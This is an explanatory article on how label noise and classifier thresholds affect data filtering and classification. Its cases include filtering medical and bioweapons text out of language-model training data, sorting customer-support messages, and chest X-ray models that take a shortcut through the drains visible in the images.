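For comparison, Rathi and Radford trained a classifier on whole documents that Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled as medical or non-medical. This classifier matched its labels better than the token classifier matched its own, but a correct label for a document can still be wrong for much of its text. Deleting the 18% of documents that the document classifier flagged removed as much non-medical text as medical text.

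Document filtering also lets medical text through. The token classifier flagged at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, so a document filter would have to delete all of those to remove every medical token.

To compare the two filters, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. They measured each model's cross-entropy loss (higher is worse) on medical and biological articles. When both filters raised the loss on medical articles by the same amount, token filtering raised the loss on biological articles less.

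The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model would need only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

### The default threshold

Except where they varied it, Rathi and Radford used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a sample of FineWeb-Edu. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

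F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The spam filter with a precision of 90% and a recall of 75% has an F1 of 0.82. F1 also equals twice the number of correctly flagged cases, divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of true cases.

That second form shows where the best threshold lies. If lowering the threshold adds a score band of n tokens, of which a share b are medical, the numerator grows by 2nb and the denominator by n, so F1 rises only if b is greater than half the current F1. The token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, so its best threshold lies roughly where the share of medical tokens in the added band drops below 45%.

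Under the earlier rule, which compares b with 1/(1 + c), this means treating a missed medical token as 1.24 times as bad as a wrongly deleted one. F1 is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't reflect how dangerous the missed text is. A developer worried about weapons would presumably want a much higher c.

### What random label errors did to the filter

To find out how much a worse classifier would matter, Rathi and Radford took the token classifier's decisions and flipped each one with a fixed probability r. A decision is correct after this step if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and got flipped. With an original accuracy of a, the error rate is

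1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.10, that is 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, or 18.8%.

They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases at high error rates made less difference.

The amount of medical text that gets through the filter may explain this pattern. If the classifier errs equally often on medical and other tokens, flipping 10% of its decisions raises the share of medical tokens it misses from 11% to 18.8%, so the model trains on 71% more medical text. For a filter that missed 40%, missing another 7.8 percentage points would increase the amount of medical text by only about a fifth.

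Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random. Random label flips let through a little of every medical topic, while a classifier that confuses immunology with ordinary biology, for example, might let through most of the immunology text and little of the rest. The experiment measures the damage from random errors, and errors concentrated in one topic could do more or less.

### Lowering the threshold

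Rathi and Radford's remedy for a poor classifier is to lower the threshold until it catches nearly all the medical text, even though this also removes a lot of other text. This trades precision for recall. The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off for a collection of 100 million tokens, 15 million of them medical.

| Threshold | Tokens removed | Medical tokens missed | Other tokens removed | Precision | Recall |
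|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 15 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 89% | 89% |
| Low | 30 million | 0.3 million | 15.3 million | 49% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold produces nearly five times as many errors, but it cuts the medical text that reaches the model by about four fifths. The model still trains on 69.7 million of the 85 million non-medical tokens. The lower threshold removes 1.3 million more medical tokens and 13.7 million more non-medical ones, so it is worthwhile if missing a medical token is more than about 10.5 times as bad as deleting a non-medical one.

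Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can make up for the lost text, because it can learn the other subjects from what remains. They tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds. Given enough scale, more aggressive filtering brought the models closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and general text well. It also raised the loss on the text they wanted to keep, and the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

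Their abstract concludes that filtering can be robust to noisy labels with enough computation, which goes further than this experiment shows. They varied the threshold of their best classifier, without the random flips, so they did not show that a low threshold can compensate for a bad classifier. Lowering the threshold could not have corrected the flipped decisions, because the flips came after the threshold was applied. With r = 0.10, even a filter that flagged every token would let a tenth of the medical text through.

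Another experiment compared six classifiers, with each one's threshold set to remove exactly 20% of tokens. The classifiers that matched the labels better also made better filters. A weaker classifier can reach the same recall at a lower threshold, but only by deleting more harmless text.

### Training on weak labels

Bad labels can also enter earlier, when the classifier is trained. Rathi and Radford first tried coarse labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token was given the label of its document or sentence. A classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than one trained on token labels. Models trained on the text it filtered also did only slightly worse, though the gap grew with scale.

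This probably works because the errors average out. The word "the" is often wrongly labeled medical in medical documents, but it also appears without that label in many other documents. "Catheter" rarely appears outside medical documents. A classifier trained on these labels will score "catheter" higher than "the", even though many of the labels are wrong.

To test labels from a weak classifier, they then trained small classifiers on up to half of the data, used them to label the other half, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. At the token level, the larger classifier was more accurate than the small one that had labeled its training data, but at the document level it was consistently less accurate.

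Rathi and Radford don't test why, but one possible reason is the number of examples. Their full training set held about 64 labelled tokens for every document, so a medical term with a wrong label in one place probably had the right label in many others. The document classifier had far fewer examples to average over. Its teacher's mistakes may also have clustered on documents that mix medicine with other subjects, and a larger classifier can learn that pattern. Training the token classifier on only as many tokens as there were documents would help separate these explanations.

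### A threshold of 0.0105

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a very low threshold in a filter for text related to biological weapons. The first stage looks for about 6,000 technical terms and passes any document with two or more of them to a classifier. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and flags a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, labelled about 30% of the classifier's 198,184 training documents. Most of the rest were scientific papers labelled by the makers of WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, or versions of those papers that a smaller Llama model rewrote as lectures, exams and articles. The papers labelled positive included those used to write the benchmark's questions, so the label is partly a proxy for what the benchmark tests.

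O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105 because they preferred removing too much text to missing dangerous text. This removed about 5% of the documents in the data for annealing, a final phase of training on text with a higher share of science and instructions. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2%, so most of the documents deleted at the lower threshold scored below 0.5 and would normally count as negative.

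If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.0105 would imply that missing a dangerous document is about 94 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. They probably aren't calibrated to this text, because a third of the training documents were positive and dangerous documents are much rarer on the web. Of the web pages that the first stage passed on, Llama labeled about 11% as dangerous. In the main training data, which came from the same web collection, a threshold of 0.5 removed about 11% of the documents passed on. If Llama's labels were right, the 0.5 threshold removed roughly the correct number of documents, though not necessarily the correct ones, and much of what the lower threshold removed was harmless. A spot-check by score, like the one described below for a harmful-text classifier, would show directly how much was harmless.

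Lowering the threshold further, to zero, would delete every document that the first stage passes to the second. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model this way, removing 9.4% of the annealing documents instead of 5%. They used the same filter for both models in the main phase of training.

| Filter on the annealing data | Weapons-related questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None in either phase | 39.7% | 56.1% |
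| Threshold of 0.0105 | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Every document passed on | 29.9% | 55.5% |

Removing the extra documents lowered the score on the weapons-related questions, where guessing would give 25%, by only half a percentage point, which may be chance. The general score fell by 2.4 points, mostly because of one reading test. On these figures, there was little reason to lower the threshold below 0.0105. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model filtered at 0.5 but left it out of this comparison, so the benefit of going as low as 0.0105 is unclear.

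### When a low threshold makes sense

A low threshold is a sound choice when missed cases do serious harm, false positives do little harm, and the cases a higher threshold would miss still score above most other documents. The first condition plausibly holds for dangerous knowledge, because a model may learn it from a few examples and developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

How much harm false positives do depends on what they contain. Ordinary web text is plentiful, and O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they deleted with scientific ones that the classifier had approved. But a medical filter's false positives are disproportionately about biology, the subject Rathi and Radford most wanted to protect, and even a large supply of unrelated text wouldn't replace them.

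The third condition depends on the ranking. If the medical text that the classifier missed is spread evenly through the low scores, it makes up the same small share of each band of text that the developers remove as they lower the threshold. They would have to delete nearly everything to catch it all. A similar problem arose with the emails that looked like invoices.

Developers can also look for methods that depend less on finding every unwanted example. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training in which labelled examples of unwanted knowledge update only a designated part of the model, which developers can later disable. Unlabelled examples of the same knowledge also tended to update mainly that part. In one test, the method was used to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two languages. When some labels were wrong, it gave a better balance than filtering between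 removing that language and keeping the other.

### Testing the model as well as the classifier

Developers judge these filters partly by accuracy against the labels and partly by what the trained model can do. They test the model because the classifier detects text about medicine, while they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. On two sets of medical exam questions, their filtered models scored close to chance, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside medicine and biology.

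In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison with their own models. At about one billion parameters, with each filter removing 20% of tokens, they measured how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. Document filtering raised it by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions. Token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering removed far more medical ability, but the damage to biology grew in about the same proportion. One setting of each filter can't show which has the better trade-off between removing medical ability and keeping biology, so this doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's result. It does show that precise labels don't prevent damage to biology.

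The verdict on filtering also depends on which ability the developers test. Glarou and Jaggi continued training the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. This took only about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their larger models could answer weapons-related questions. Further training on about 300 million tokens of related papers had still not restored this ability in the filtered models.

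## Sorting support messages: random errors and look-alike errors

Rathi and Radford flipped their medical filter's decisions at random. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared random label errors with systematic ones, using a classifier for customer messages. Replacing a fifth of the training labels with the most easily confused answer lowered accuracy more than twice as much as replacing a fifth with random answers.

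### Two ways to corrupt the same labels

The classifier, Laya, reads a message and a question with a fixed list of answers, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives each answer a probability. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the 2,818 training messages and the 1,065 test messages. Khan and Misri gave the language model an intended answer and asked it to write messages that matched. The same model then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and they discarded every message where the two answers differed. The largest task sorts messages into twelve support topics, and others cover urgency, hardware faults and routing in several languages.

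Laya answered 69.4% of the test questions correctly before training on these messages and 86.9% afterwards. Khan and Misri then corrupted some of the training labels and left the test labels alone. In one version, they replaced the correct answer with another option chosen at random. In the other, they always replaced a given answer with the same wrong one, which was the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels had scored highest. The mislabeled login questions, for example, were all labeled as password questions.

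| Training labels | Labels changed | Accuracy | Change in points | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 86.9% | – | +6.6 |
| 10% random errors | 263 | 86.7% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% random errors | 548 | 83.5% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% random errors | 1,103 | 78.1% | −8.7 | −24.3 |
| 20% swapped for the partner | 548 | 79.4% | −7.4 | −7.2 |

The swapped labels did nearly as much damage as random errors in twice as many labels. A much simpler classifier, based on the frequency of words and letter sequences, showed the same pattern when trained on the same corrupted labels. With 20% of the labels corrupted, it lost 6.9 points to random errors and 10.1 to swaps. With 40% corrupted, it lost 19.5 points to random errors and 35.1 to swaps.

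The wrong labels themselves caused the loss, not a shortage of good examples. Deleting the 548 corrupted rows would have left 2,270 clean ones, and Laya reached 87.0% with only 2,108. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random errors was equivalent to about 1,098 clean rows, and with 20% swaps to about 455.

Each noisy result comes from a single training run. The loss of 0.2 points at 10% has a 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 1.4, so a true loss of one point is quite possible. The four-point gap between the two versions at 20% is harder to attribute to chance, since four clean runs differed by only about 0.1 points, though noisy runs may vary more. Khan and Misri also chose the partners using the clean models' answers on the test messages, which may exaggerate the damage from swaps.

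A larger limitation is that the messages are synthetic and no human labelled any of them. To see which pattern real disagreements resemble, Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label the test messages. It disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with named options, it picked the partner, against about nine expected by chance. The count fell to 11 when they chose the partners without using any of the disputed messages, so the evidence that such errors favour the confusable answer is weak.

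### From over-confident to under-confident

With clean labels, Laya's average probability for its chosen answer was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy. In every noisy run, the average probability was lower than the accuracy. With 40% random errors, the average probability was about 54% and the accuracy was 78%.

Training on noisy labels should have roughly this effect. A model that answers 78% of questions correctly would match only about half of the labels if 40% of them were wrong, so Laya's confidence was close to the accuracy it would have had against corrupted labels. Part of the shift may come from a later step, when the training program adjusts the probabilities using a held-back tenth of the training rows. Those rows contained the same share of wrong labels, and Khan and Misri didn't separate the two effects.

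Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, would not have shown this change because it averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy and ignores its direction. It was 7.0% for the clean models and 6.4% with 10% random errors, although the gap had reversed.

If a company sends staff every message scored below 0.7, training on noisy labels would make it send far too many. Lowering the threshold could fix that, but it wouldn't correct the extra messages that Laya now gets wrong.

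### Why errors that agree do more harm

The twelve support topics have about 95 training messages each. Suppose a fifth of the login messages, or 19, have wrong labels. Random errors spread these messages over the eleven other topics, an average of fewer than two per topic. Look-alike errors put all 19 under "password", where they form a consistent pattern that the classifier can fit.

The difference matters most when few messages share a feature. Suppose five login messages contain the same phrase and each has a 20% chance of a wrong label. If every wrong label is "password", that label will outnumber "login" about 6% of the time. If the wrong labels are scattered over eleven topics, some wrong topic will outnumber "login" only about 0.4% of the time, because each topic gets fewer of the errors.

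More data would shrink both figures, but it wouldn't help with ambiguous messages. Suppose 55% of the messages with a certain wording are about logins and 45% are about passwords. A fifth of the login labels change to "password", and a fifth of the password labels change to a third topic. That leaves 44% labelled "login" and 47% labelled "password", so the classifier learns the wrong answer however many examples it is trained on. If the errors were random instead, "login" would still lead by about 45% to 37%.

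Unlike random errors, Khan and Misri's swaps always replace an option with the same wrong one, and that wrong option is plausible. They didn't test fixed swaps between unrelated options. That test would keep the first difference and remove most of the second, so it would show how much of the 7.4 points comes from each.

### A look-alike group that outranks real cases

The swaps were still class-conditional, because every message on a topic had the same chance of a wrong label. But people's mistakes tend to concentrate on particular kinds of message. Suppose a company wants to detect account takeovers, where a thief gets into a customer's account. Its staff label 1,000 old messages and make 85 mistakes. They miss 5 takeovers among customers whose details have changed and 20 among customers who report strange purchases. They also label as takeovers 60 messages from customers who had only locked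 themselves out.

| Message | Number | True takeovers | Labelled as takeovers | Score | Score if the 85 errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone changed my details" | 100 | 95 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| "I'm locked out" | 100 | 10 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| "I didn't buy this" | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Everything else | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

If the classifier cannot distinguish the messages within each group, it will learn the scores in the fifth column. The company would like to flag the changed details and the strange purchases, which would catch 155 of the 165 takeovers with a precision of 78%, but no threshold flags only those two groups. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the changed details and misses 70 takeovers. A threshold of 0.6 adds the locked-out customers, which brings in 10 takeovers and 90 false alarms. Any threshold low enough to flag the strange purchases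 also includes those false alarms.

The last column shows what would happen if every message had the same 8.5% chance of a wrong label. The number of errors would be about the same, but the scores would stay in the right order and a threshold of 0.5 would flag exactly the two groups the company wants.

### When the ranking survives

The result that errors concentrated on doubtful cases preserve the ranking requires a further condition. Menon and colleagues take the share of true positives that labellers miss and subtract the share of true negatives they wrongly label positive. This difference must never increase as the true probability rises. The takeover example breaks the condition because the difference rises from 0 − 0.67 = −0.67 for the locked-out customers to 0.33 − 0 = 0.33 for the strange purchases.

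A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows why the direction of the errors matters. Suppose labellers make no mistakes on cases with a true probability above one half, but below that they label half of the negatives as positive. A case with a true probability of 0.45 then scores 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.73, and ranks above a case at 0.60. If the labellers instead miss half of the positives below one half, the first case's score drops to about 0.23, so it still ranks below the second.

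In another counterexample, the chance of a wrong label is half the true probability p. The score is then p(1.5 − p), which peaks at p = 0.75 and then falls. A company that raised its threshold to 0.55 to keep only the most certain cases would keep those with a true probability between about 0.64 and 0.86 and lose those above that range.

Suppose instead that the chance f of a wrong label varies from case to case but is the same for positives and negatives. To flag cases whose true probability exceeds a given value t, the threshold on the noisy score has to be

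t + f(1 − 2t).

If the company wants to flag every message with at least a 20% chance of being a takeover, it should set the threshold at 0.20 for messages with clean labels and 0.38 for messages whose labels are wrong 30% of the time. With class-conditional noise, as with the gamma-ray telescope, one corrected threshold is enough. Here the company would need a different threshold for each kind of message and would have to know f for each.

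### How much of the signal is left

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure the damage case by case with what they call relative signal strength. For two classes, with p the true probability and s the probability of a positive noisy label, it is

(s − ½)/(p − ½),

or zero if s and p lie on opposite sides of one half. The changed-details messages have a strength of 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. The locked-out customers and the strange purchases both have a strength of zero, because most of their labels favour the wrong answer.

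With more than two classes, the strength is calculated by dividing the right answer's lead over each rival after the noise by its lead before, and taking the smallest ratio. For a plain login message with twelve possible topics, 20% random errors leave a strength of 0.78, and 20% swaps leave 0.60. Zhu and colleagues' bounds imply that the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the strength, so swaps would require about 1.7 times as many examples as random errors.

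Extra data doesn't help with cases that have no signal. If they make up a share ε of all cases in a two-class problem, no method can guarantee an error rate closer than about ε/2 to the best possible classifier's without information beyond the noisy labels. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes within ε, plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. In the worst case, then, elaborate corrections can't do much better than no correction. Knowing the noise rates or relabelling some of the cases are two ways to get around this limit.

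The share of wrong labels can be a poor guide to ε. CIFAR-10N is a set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by people who sometimes made mistakes. About 40% of the labels in its "Worst" set are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one simple classifier on these labels and another on the correct ones, then used the two classifiers' predictions to estimate the signal strength for each test image. They conjecture that the noisy labels favour the wrong answer for at most about 4% of images.

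They also trained a simple linear classifier on the "Worst" labels as if they were correct, and it classified 95.7% of the test images correctly. The best specialised method they compared it with reached 96.3%. On CIFAR-100N, which has a hundred classes, the simple classifier scored 83.2% and the best specialised method scored 73.8%. These results owe much to the image features, which came from DINOv2, a large network trained on other images without labels.

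People's mistakes on these photographs surely depend on the image, but they did little harm because the right label was usually still the most common one. With ten classes, wrong labels can be spread over nine alternatives. With only two, every wrong label on a negative case is "positive", so the errors can cancel only if they are spread across different kinds of case.

Oyen, Kucer and colleagues identify limits to this protection in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. With ten classes and uniformly random errors, the best possible classifier keeps giving the right answers until 90% of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels in each class belong mostly to particular other classes, the limit can drop to 50%. That may be why the word-frequency classifier lost so much accuracy when 40% of its labels were swapped.

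When the errors depend on the features of a case, accuracy can fall at much lower error rates. Errors near the boundary between two classes do harm if they move it, but Oyen and colleagues found the worst damage when wrong labels create a new boundary far from the true one. The locked-out customers are an example. Only a tenth of them are victims, so a classifier trained on good labels would easily reject the group. Wrong labels make it flag the whole group instead, and most of those flags are false alarms.

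### Memorising wrong labels

A network can also reproduce wrong labels that follow no pattern. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that large networks can fit their training labels almost perfectly even when the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

Later work made this look less alarming. Rolnick and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks could still classify new images well when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones, though they needed more data. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, describe how networks first fit the correctly labelled examples and only later memorise the wrong labels. Many researchers therefore stop training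 early.

Another option is to limit how much the classifier can memorise. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a full image network lost accuracy as they added random errors to its training labels. Linear classifiers on fixed features lost very little, because they had too few parameters to memorise thousands of individual exceptions.

Neither remedy is likely to work on the messages from locked-out customers. The mislabelled messages share a simple feature, so a network could learn their wrong labels as early as it learns any real category, and even a linear classifier can represent the pattern. Two well-known methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, treat examples that the network is slow to fit as probably mislabelled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* tested both on labels that a pool of classifiers gave to degraded inputs, such as a photograph of a dog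 with so little contrast that it looks like a cat. The methods failed in ways that did not appear when unreliable labellers made errors at similar rates.

It isn't clear whether memorisation contributed to Laya's losses. Khan and Misri trained it for only four passes through the data and didn't measure how many of the corrupted labels it reproduced.

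## Chest X-rays: when a model recognises the treatment instead of the disease

In the invented support data, locked-out customers outranked real victims because staff had mislabelled them. A classifier trained on correct labels can also rank cases badly if a feature other than the target condition predicts those labels well. The best-known medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube shows up clearly on an X-ray, and models trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to rely on it.

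### Labels taken from written reports

An X-ray classifier needs many thousands of labelled images, and paying radiologists to label them is expensive. Hospitals already keep a written report on most X-rays, so dataset makers use software to extract labels from the reports. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) did this for eight diseases and 108,948 X-rays. An expanded version, ChestX-ray14, covers 14 findings in 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. The software matches keywords for each disease and checks for negations, so that a sentence ruling out a collapsed lung doesn't produce a positive label.

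*CheXpert* (2019) covers 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. It also has 14 categories, but each label can be positive, negative or uncertain.

The labels can be wrong because the software misreads the report or because the report doesn't describe everything in the image. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked the labels by re-reading 50 images from each class of ChestX-ray14. He used a permissive rule that accepted any label the image could plausibly support, and a second rule closer to normal clinical practice.

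| Label | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule | Correct, dataset makers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not given |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The makers' estimates come from a different collection of X-rays, and Oakden-Rayner takes them as evidence that the labels match the reports. The reports themselves are a bigger source of error, because radiologists leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about or doesn't need. A whole report may state only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. Better text software can't recover findings that are missing from the report.

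The emphysema labels were unreliable for a simpler reason. Emphysema is a lung disease, but 86% of the images with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, a different condition in which air is trapped under the skin.

Oakden-Rayner checked only whether the label on each image was correct, so his figures measure the precision of the labels. They don't show how many diseased patients were missing the label.

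### Performance with and without a drain

The pneumothorax label seems to be one of the best in the table, but it was correct for only 60% of the positive images without a chest drain. About 80% of the positive images contained a drain, and in many of those the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. The 60% figure is rough, since a sample of 50 with the usual share of drains would include only about ten images without one.

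*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without.

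The paper's term for this problem is hidden stratification, meaning that a labelled class contains distinct groups that the labels don't separate. Here the model does worse on the group in more danger, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital that saw only the 0.87 figure would overestimate how well the model finds untreated patients.

### Who drops out when the threshold rises

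Suppose a hospital uses such a model to choose which X-rays a radiologist reads first. Of 1,000 patients, 80 have a collapsed lung with a drain and 20 have one without a drain. We can use these invented figures to compare two thresholds.

| Threshold | Treated patients found, of 80 | Untreated patients found, of 20 | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78 | 14 | 88 | 51% | 92% |
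| High | 72 | 3 | 15 | 83% | 75% |

Raising the threshold improves precision and cuts total errors from 96 to 40. Only 17 of the 90 patients who are no longer flagged have a collapsed lung, so the score-band rule supports the change. But 11 of those 17 are untreated. The model still detects 90% of the collapsed lungs in patients who already have a drain, but now only 15% of those in untreated patients.

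The rule fails here because it weights every missed patient equally. If missing a treated patient does no harm, the only additional misses that matter at the higher threshold are 11 patients who need help, in exchange for 73 fewer false positives. The higher threshold is then worthwhile only if missing one of these patients is less than about 6.6 times as bad as a false positive, and few doctors would rate missing a life-threatening condition that low.

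Lowering the threshold finds more untreated patients, but patients who have a drain for another reason may still score higher, so the radiologist would have to read their X-rays first.

### Why correct labels don't prevent the shortcut

In a hypothetical dataset, radiologists have checked every image and every label is right. One patient in ten has a collapsed lung. Drains appear in 80% of those patients and in 5% of everyone else. So 64% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with about 2% of those without one. A model fitted to these labels should give drains a lot of weight, because they predict the label.

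Label error causes a different kind of failure. Oakden-Rayner also studied MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays that radiologists had labelled normal or abnormal. By his reading, 40% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labelled "normal". A model that he and colleagues trained on those labels had an area under the curve of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for joint disease. Relabelling could improve the result for joint disease, although signs of the disease can also be hard to see.

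Drains in the ChestX-ray14 images give the model a shortcut even where the labels are right. The labels are also least reliable for images without drains, so the model had poorer examples of untreated disease to learn from.

Once a treated patient's lung has re-expanded, a positive label is correct when the category is meant to cover everyone diagnosed with pneumothorax, but wrong when it is meant to cover only lungs that still need treatment. Relabelling these patients as negative would weaken the link between drains and positive labels, so defining the category more clearly could remove part of the shortcut.

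### Refusing to answer when confidence is low

A threshold can also determine when a model abstains, as in the medical tests by Nagaraj and colleagues. In selective classification, the model gives each answer a confidence value and abstains when that value is below the threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and developers hope it also raises selective accuracy.

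Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether everyone benefits. They used five datasets in which a feature outside the intended category tends to go with one of the labels:

- photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour, where sex was the extra feature
- photographs of birds, labelled by type, where the background was the extra feature
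- CheXpert X-rays, labelled for fluid around the lungs, where the extra feature was a support device such as a tube
- online comments, labelled for toxicity, where the extra feature was a mention of an identity group
- pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one contradicts the other, where the extra feature was a negative word such as "never"

For the X-rays, they picked images so that fluid and devices usually appeared together. They then divided each dataset by both label and feature. Patients with fluid but no device formed one group, for example, and a model that relied on devices would tend to miss them.

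Refusing more cases improved average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and in some groups accuracy fell. Jones and colleagues also calculated that the worst-served groups would have done better if the model had refused the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group.

### When refusing more cases lowers accuracy

The paper explains the result with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus that confidence when its answer is wrong. Confidence is half the log-odds the model gives its chosen answer, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0, and a probability of about 0.88 to a confidence of 1.

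The theorem applies to any group whose margins are spread symmetrically around their mean and whose cumulative distribution has a logarithm that is concave below the mean, as the normal distribution does. If the model is right about at least half of such a group when it answers every case, raising the threshold never lowers the group's accuracy. If it is right about less than half, raising the threshold never increases the group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that if the concavity condition fails, some shift of the distribution up or down breaks this pattern.

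The reason is easiest to see with normal distributions. If the margins have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then among answers with confidence t the share that are right is

1/(1 + e^(−2μt/σ²)).

At zero confidence, half of the answers are right. That share rises with confidence if μ is positive and falls if μ is negative. When μ is negative, the group's least confident answers are its most accurate, and by the score-band rule, refusing them lowers the accuracy of the rest.

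In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 follow the usual pattern and have either both a drain and the disease or neither. The other 100 have only one of the two. The model's margins have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 1 in the first and −0.5 in the second. The developers first let the model answer every case, then set the confidence threshold at 1.

| Patients | Right and wrong, all cases answered | Accuracy | Right and wrong, threshold of 1 | Accuracy |
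|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with the usual pairing | 757 and 143 | 84% | 450 and 20 | 96% |
| 100 with the unusual pairing | 31 and 69 | 31% | 7 and 31 | 18% |
| All 1,000 | 788 and 212 | 79% | 457 and 51 | 90% |

Average accuracy rises by 11 points, but accuracy in the smaller group falls by 13. The model refused 62 cases in that group and had been right about 24 of them (39%), a higher rate than on the cases it kept. In the larger group, it had been right about 71% of the cases it refused and 96% of those it kept. If it had refused the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group, accuracy in the smaller group would have been about 52%.

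The model's accuracy at the same confidence also differs between the two groups. When it gives an answer a probability of 0.88, that answer is right 88% of the time in the larger group and 27% of the time in the smaller one.

A group can also fall further behind while its accuracy improves. If the second group's mean margin were 0.25, the same threshold would raise its accuracy from 60% to 68% but widen the gap between the groups from 24 points to 27.

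The harm depends on what happens to the refused cases. A patient whose X-ray goes to a radiologist may be better off than one who gets a wrong answer. The 31 patients in the smaller group whose wrong answers pass the confidence threshold are in greater danger, particularly if doctors trust the model more because of its 90% average.

### Newer models still use the drain

Both papers tested older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models trained on both medical images and text. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), all six did better on X-rays with drains.

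Pedersen and colleagues studied one of the six, MedCLIP, by training simple classifiers on the outputs of its successive layers. On ChestX-ray14, the classifier for the last layer had an area under the curve of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. That gap is much smaller than the one from 2019, but the two may not be comparable, because they also divided the patients without pneumothorax by drain. If they compared patients only within each group, the drain couldn't have helped the classifier distinguish patients with pneumothorax from those without.

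Their other evidence is suggestive but weaker. Confidence was similar across the groups in the early layers and diverged in the later ones. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern when they planted artificial shortcuts at particular spots in images.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested the shortcut more directly. They built training sets in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. In one kind of test, every patient had either both pneumothorax and a drain or neither. In the other, every patient had exactly one of the two.

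An ordinary neural network trained on their CheXpert data had an area under the curve of 0.995 on the first test and 0.23 on the second. The second figure is well below chance, so on that test the network usually ranked healthy patients with drains above untreated patients with collapsed lungs.

### Ranking as the limit on selective classifiers

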